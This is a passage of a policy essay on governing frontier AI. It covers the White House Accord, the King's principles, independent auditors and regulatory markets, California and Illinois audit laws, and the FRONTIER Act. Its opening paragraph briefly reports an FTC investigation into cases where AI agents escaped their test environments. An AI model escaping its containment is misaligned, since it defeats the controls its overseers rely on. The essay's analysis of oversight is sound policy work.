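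Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, is more confident that the FTC can enforce the commitments, and notes that it has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The investigation covers the controls on AI agents and the cases where agents escaped their test environments. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. If Gadinis is right that the FTC now answers to the White House, a president who had praised the companies for policing themselves could discourage the FTC from suing them.

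### Flexibility and self-policing

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the missing details partly as an advantage. Government rules can quickly become outdated, whereas a company under the accord can change its controls as its models change. It can also choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An audit might find a weakness before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, a court could use the records to judge whether the company was reckless or had missed a danger that nobody knew about.

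This is a reasonable defence of leaving the methods open. It doesn't justify letting companies decide what counts as independence, which changes much more slowly than AI does. The Cato Institute also expects audits to reassure the public, but the public can't learn much from a report that the company keeps private.

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves well while racing each other. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who wants legal liability and regulation because the American public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questions whether the laboratories' intentions match the public's interests. Wang and colleagues gave companies middling scores on their 2023 promises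 to the White House, which lends the critics some support.

The Cato Institute shares some of these doubts. The accord would not bind a new developer that hadn't signed it, and smaller companies had no part in writing rules that courts might later treat as normal practice. The institute also worries about the government's freedom to punish companies. Nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a developer from a lawsuit, or whether officials might use export controls against a company whose safeguards they considered inadequate, as they did against Anthropic in June.

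Critics mostly want to limit what companies can do, while the Cato Institute also wants to limit what officials can do to them. A statute could do both by defining an independent audit and listing the penalties for failing to get one. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which has similar requirements.

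### The King's principles

King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings American and European leaders together, then ran further talks and published ten principles on 4 December. HeadTopics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop them.

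The talks were confidential, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which company asked for which wording or what the participants removed. By contrast, the chairs of the European code published their drafts, so campaigners could trace how discrimination was removed from the compulsory list.

Executives from the same four companies, as well as from Microsoft and Amazon, attended the launch at Buckingham Palace. Attendance is weaker evidence of support than a signature, but some of the backing was explicit. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for working with governments, said developers had a responsibility to let safety set the pace of progress. Demis Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, welcomed the attempt to look "beyond regulation" to questions about values. The president of the Royal Academy of Engineering also supported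 the principles, and said engineers now had to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

The principles are firm but general about human control. According to WSOC-TV, they say that humans must always be in control of AI because the "stakes are ultimate", and that AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design. If an AI agent carries out a thousand steps overnight while its user sleeps, the user may be able to stop it the next morning but does not approve what it does. A developer could support the principle whether it takes control to mean the ability to stop an AI or approval of its actions.

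The principle on harm is more specific. The National quotes it as "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." A deployer is a company that uses a model, such as a bank that builds a customer assistant on it. If the assistant leaked account details and customers lost £1 million, a developer that endorsed this principle couldn't consistently claim that its responsibility ended when it sold the model. But "proportionate" might mean half each, or nine tenths for whichever company ignored a warning. A court would have to divide the loss under existing law.

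The drafters did not intend the principles to prescribe a system of regulation, and the King told guests that the principles could never be the final word. The secrecy is therefore easier to excuse than it was for the European code, which helps companies show that they comply with a law. The secrecy would matter more if a legislature or court later relied on the principles.

### What a head of state can authorise

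Trump has a much stronger democratic claim than King Charles because Americans elected him. But a president's power to make rules must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because neither authorized it. Trump did not try to turn the accord into law, so his signature shows that he approves of the companies' promises but doesn't give the companies a right to set safety rules for anyone else.

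Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* reports that Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". Grimm thinks a constitution must create and limit public power, but the accord does neither, and the public can't remove the directors who sit on the new board committees. The accord fits Teubner's looser idea of a corporate constitution a little better, since it covers who checks a company's controls as well as the controls themselves.

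A president's endorsement could still matter if it counts as the permission that Wolf describes. Trump has given voters some reasons for leaving the task to companies, mainly that regulation would stifle the industry. Americans can hold him and his party responsible for that choice. But he signed before the companies had agreed on any detailed standards, so he can't have approved their content. He would come closer to authorising the standards if his officials reviewed each one and published their reasons for accepting it, and closer still if Congress had given them the power to reject it.

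Grimm's worry about bargains between governments and companies applies here too. An administration that can point to an accord has an easier excuse for not proposing a law. But the accord doesn't bind Congress, which can pass the FRONTIER Act whether or not the companies keep their promises.

The King can't authorise rules for AI companies. By convention he acts on the advice of ministers and stays out of party politics, so his influence comes from prestige and his ability to bring people together. One advantage is that a company could turn down his invitation without much fear, whereas refusing to sign a document at the White House is riskier when the same administration can restrict exports of the company's models. Companies' support for the King's principles is therefore probably more voluntary, though it also requires less of them. The palace may make the text look more official than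 it is, which is close to what Abiri calls legitimacy-washing.

### The governments that wanted more

On 21 September, eight days before the White House meeting, another group of leaders asked for something stronger. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Union as supporters. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa were among those who backed it.

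Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) sets out the leaders' demands. Developers should face mandatory tests before they deploy a model, and independent evaluators should have enough access to judge its risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Members of the United Nations should also explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify that developers follow them, and call governments together when a model passes an agreed level of capability.

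Under the White House Accord, the companies meet to write the standards. The 21 countries and the EU want governments to have that role, perhaps through the new institution. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluators, which neither the accord's four layers nor its deadlines provide. Their text is the only one of the three that the Nairobi vaccine researcher's government has endorsed. She can vote against that government if she thinks it chose badly, and Kenya would have some claim to a say in the institution's rules.

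The statement is no more binding than the company pledges, though. It sets no capability thresholds and creates no institution, and a prime minister's signature, like Trump's, doesn't change the law. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. The signatories can make rules for their own markets, as the EU already has, but they need American consent to inspect a laboratory in California.

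Britain and France were also missing from the list in September. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since said he will use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to negotiate a global agreement on AI. He wants leaders to ratify it at a summit in Manchester in November 2027.

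## Private verifiers under public licence

The White House Accord tells companies to hire outside auditors but lets them decide who counts as one. California and Illinois have passed laws on the subject, and Congress is considering others. A licensed independent verifier is still a private organisation, but its authority comes partly from a government that can take it back. This partly answers the constitutional objection, though a lot depends on who decides how much risk is acceptable.

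### A market in regulation

The idea is older than these laws. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments should create a market in which private regulators compete for customers. A rule on biological risk would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a limit on how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon.
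2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, after each has shown that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. It requires every developer to buy the services of one of them.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and checks whether the developer follows them.
5. The government monitors the results and revokes the licence of any private regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

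A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that a private regulator would get its power over a developer from their contract and from the government, which could authorise the regulator to collect fines.

The first step is the most important for legitimacy. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the European code and California's SB 53, each developer chooses its own threshold. In a regulatory market, a government would choose it, and voters could replace that government. The private regulators would only work out how to meet the government's goal.

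### Choosing the mildest regulator

A developer that pays for its own regulation has a reason to pick whichever regulator will demand the least. Clark and Hadfield respond that private regulators would compete on things like price and convenience rather than on how well they protect the public, because each must achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence.

This answer works only if a lenient regulator is likely enough to lose its licence. Suppose a private regulator could attract two more developers by going easy on them, which would add $4 million a year to its profits. Its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. If *p* is the chance each year that the government notices the leniency and revokes the licence, being lenient pays whenever:

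4 > 40*p*, or *p* < 10%

If a lenient regulator had a 5 per cent chance of losing its licence, it would gain $4 million for an expected loss of $2 million. The government would have to raise that chance above 10 per cent to make leniency unprofitable.

Lenient private regulators could be difficult to detect and punish in frontier AI. Biological attacks are too rare to expose a lenient regulator reliably, so the government would need its own experts to repeat some of the tests. The threat of revoking a licence is also less believable if very few organisations can test frontier models. Revoking one of two licences would leave developers with a single supplier, so officials might tolerate poor work. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study that models regulatory markets mathematically, also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the start-ups meant to regulate them.

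*Both eyes open* also warns against rewarding private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave well whenever their regulator was checking carefully, so the regulator would earn nothing for its effort and have a reason to stop trying. The study recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward if the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This seems sensible, but it again requires a government that can find what expert regulators missed.

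### Car tests and factory audits

New York's vehicle emissions tests resembled a small regulatory market. The state set the limits and licensed private garages to do the testing, and drivers chose which garage to use. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is what one would expect if drivers chose garages that were more likely to pass them, but the study didn't assign competitors at random, so other differences between the garages might explain part of the pattern.

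A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence. Polluting factories there had to submit environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They selected some factories at random for a different system, in which the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Later, auditors in this system also earned more for accurate reports.

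Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system reported much more accurately, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. The experiment introduced several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It suggests that auditors can do honest work when their income doesn't depend on pleasing the company they audit.

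The lesson probably applies to AI, with some complications. Repeating a test might be less conclusive for a model than for smoke from a chimney, because two competent testers could disagree about how much the model helps with a biological weapon. There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories in Gujarat, so an auditor would soon know most of its possible future employers. A state could still charge each developer a fee, assign the auditors, and have another team repeat a sample of the tests.

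### What California and Illinois enacted

None of the three state laws passed to date goes that far. California's governor signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a designation for "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The third, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year.

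| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may verify | AI auditors with proven expertise, including universities and non-profits | Registered auditors | A competent third party with no financial stake in the developer, or the reverse |
| Who approves them | The Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers them but doesn't endorse them | The developer chooses, without state approval |
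| Which standard applies | Methods the verifier proposes, which the agency reviews | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The Act's requirements, including compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Who pays | The audited company may pay | The audited company may pay | The developer |
| What is published | The agency's criteria | Details about each auditor, but not its audit reports | A summary and a redacted audit report |
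| Legal benefit | A court can consider the audit as evidence | The auditor may sell audits that assess compliance with state law | The developer avoids a penalty for having no audit |
| Who can withdraw approval | The agency | The agency, after giving notice and a chance to respond | There is no approval to withdraw |

**SB 813** is the closest of the three to a licence. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Possible grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. But the law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary.

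The law also sets no outcome for verifiers to achieve. An applicant proposes its own tests and measures, and the agency decides whether the applicant is qualified. Unless its criteria prevent this, the agency could approve two verifiers with very different standards for acceptable biological risk, and a developer could hire the less strict one.

The agency must set up working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults a longer list of groups "as appropriate", including consumer, labour and civil society organisations. It can also invite them to join the working groups, but it doesn't have to.

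A developer's main reason to take part is the possible benefit in court. Suppose an attacker uses a developer's model and a family sues the developer. Under SB 813, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could use the audit to show that it had been careful, and the family could still argue that the test was too easy. This is a better compromise than immunity, which would let a private verifier decide in advance that victims had no claim.

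The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, as the bill's source. Advocacy groups commonly suggest laws, and elected legislators voted on this one. But Fathom's role means that its praise for similar bills isn't independent evidence that they will work.

**AB 1405** is compulsory, but only for auditors. From January 2029, they must register before offering or carrying out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Registration lets customers see who the auditor is and which standards it uses, but doesn't show that the state has tested the auditor's competence.

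Under the law's independence rules, auditors can't assess their own work, and a firm can't assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject within the past 12 months. An individual auditor can't seek a job with the company during the audit, but could seek one the day after it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and their board investigates complaints about them.

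The auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must disclose anything within its scope that the auditor couldn't assess, which would help a careful director. This law gives the public no right to see the report, so a developer could keep an embarrassing one private.

**SB 315** is the only one of the three that requires an audit. From January 2028, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read sensitive documents on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report names the people involved and explains their methods and any conflicts of interest, so other experts can criticise the audit.

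The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover a missing audit and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But developers still write their own frameworks, so, as under SB 53, a developer that sets a very loose limit on biological risk can comply by staying within it. *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the bill as a sign that they didn't expect it to be onerous.

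SB 813 and SB 315 both ban fees that depend on the auditor's findings, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a favourable report. But it can still put pressure on the auditor, because it can hire a different one the next year. The Gujarat experiment suggests that legislators should give more weight to who chooses the auditor than they did in these bills.

### The FRONTIER Act and its November revision

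A federal bill would go further by asking verifiers to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. It began as part of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verifiers and would require developers to hire them for regular audits. If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate, it would explain what the developer should do differently.

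The two representatives introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Fathom (2026), the bill set a single public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and let the government revoke the licences of verifiers whose work proved unreliable. This is recognisably a regulatory market. But "adequate" is as vague as "acceptable" is in the EU's AI Act. Each verifier would have to decide how much risk was too much, and developers could choose among verifiers based on their answers.

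It matters a good deal whether a verifier can only advise companies or can also give them orders. A congressional aide told Transformer in June that the bill would make companies do whatever their verifier thought necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Fathom was still asking in July for more power to make companies fix problems early, which suggests that the introduced version was weaker than the aide described. If Congress did give verifiers binding power, a public agency would probably need the power to overrule them. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court objected to private companies regulating their competitors. A verifier isn't a competitor, so it has less of a conflict of interest, but it would still be giving orders on the government's behalf.

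The most controversial part of the package was its effect on state law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, the package would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois voters would then have lost a compulsory audit that their legislature had approved, although Congress, which they also elect, would have made the decision.

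Trahan reversed this in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

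According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised act was one of three serious proposals in Congress by early December. The others were the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require the regulator's approval before any release of an advanced model, while FRONTIER was the least prescriptive. None of them was law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers.

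### Public regulators and resident monitors

According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California also began to consider stronger measures in November, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. These were only proposals, so no developer yet had to let a monitor in. A monitor could notice a change in a company's conduct months before an annual auditor arrived. The monitors' independence would depend heavily on who appointed and paid them, because people who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their views.

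Australia's plan of 10 November for compulsory rules and a new regulator relies more directly on the state. It isn't clear yet who would choose the independent evaluators, but the general design separates measuring a model's risks from deciding whether they are acceptable, two jobs that a regulatory market combines. For example, an outside evaluator could report how much help a model gives a novice with a virus, and a public official would decide whether that was too much. People who disagreed with the decision would know which minister was responsible.

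An Australian regulator would have to compete with developers, which pay far more, for people who can understand the evaluators' work. Licensing private regulators is supposed to solve this problem, but a government that can't judge a test also can't tell which licences to revoke. Both systems therefore need some capable public staff. The Australian regulator would need more of them, but the decision about risk would stay in public hands.

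### A state licence for a worldwide product

Illinois can decide who must get an audit before selling AI in the state, and California can decide which auditors its agency trusts. Neither state can decide how much risk people in Kenya should accept, yet a developer may release a model in Kenya as soon as a verifier licensed in the United States approves it.

The state laws reach some foreign companies. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part" in Illinois. A large enough French company would probably have to file one if its model was available to users in Chicago. Illinois will let developers comply by following equivalent federal rules, once its emergency management agency has identified some. The Act has no similar provision for foreign rules, so work done for the European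 code wouldn't automatically satisfy it. SB 813 is more flexible, since it directs California's agency to accept reports written for similar requirements where practicable, and those requirements don't have to be American.

People abroad would benefit from these laws in a few ways. The vaccine researcher in Nairobi could read the redacted audit that Illinois makes a developer publish. She could also report an auditor's misconduct to California, because AB 1405 lets any "natural person" file a complaint, without mentioning residence. But she would rarely have enough evidence, since the audit report would normally go only to the company. She also can't vote for the officials who choose the criteria or decide whether to remove the auditor.

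For her, then, an American licence is mainly information about the auditor's competence, useful in the same way as a foreign doctor's qualifications. Kenya would still need to decide for itself whether to rely on it. The European Union similarly examines each accounting standard before making it law. A government could likewise recognise a foreign verifier on conditions and withdraw recognition if the verifier did poor work.

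A small country would have trouble making that threat effective. Suppose a developer earns 0.5 per cent of its revenue in each of 15 countries. If one of them stopped accepting the developer's verifier, the company might ignore the decision and leave that market. If all 15 recognised verifiers jointly, they could put 7.5 per cent of its revenue at risk, which is enough for the company to agree to meet them. They would first have to agree on a threshold, and the researcher in Nairobi might not like the one they chose, but she would at least have a government involved in choosing it.
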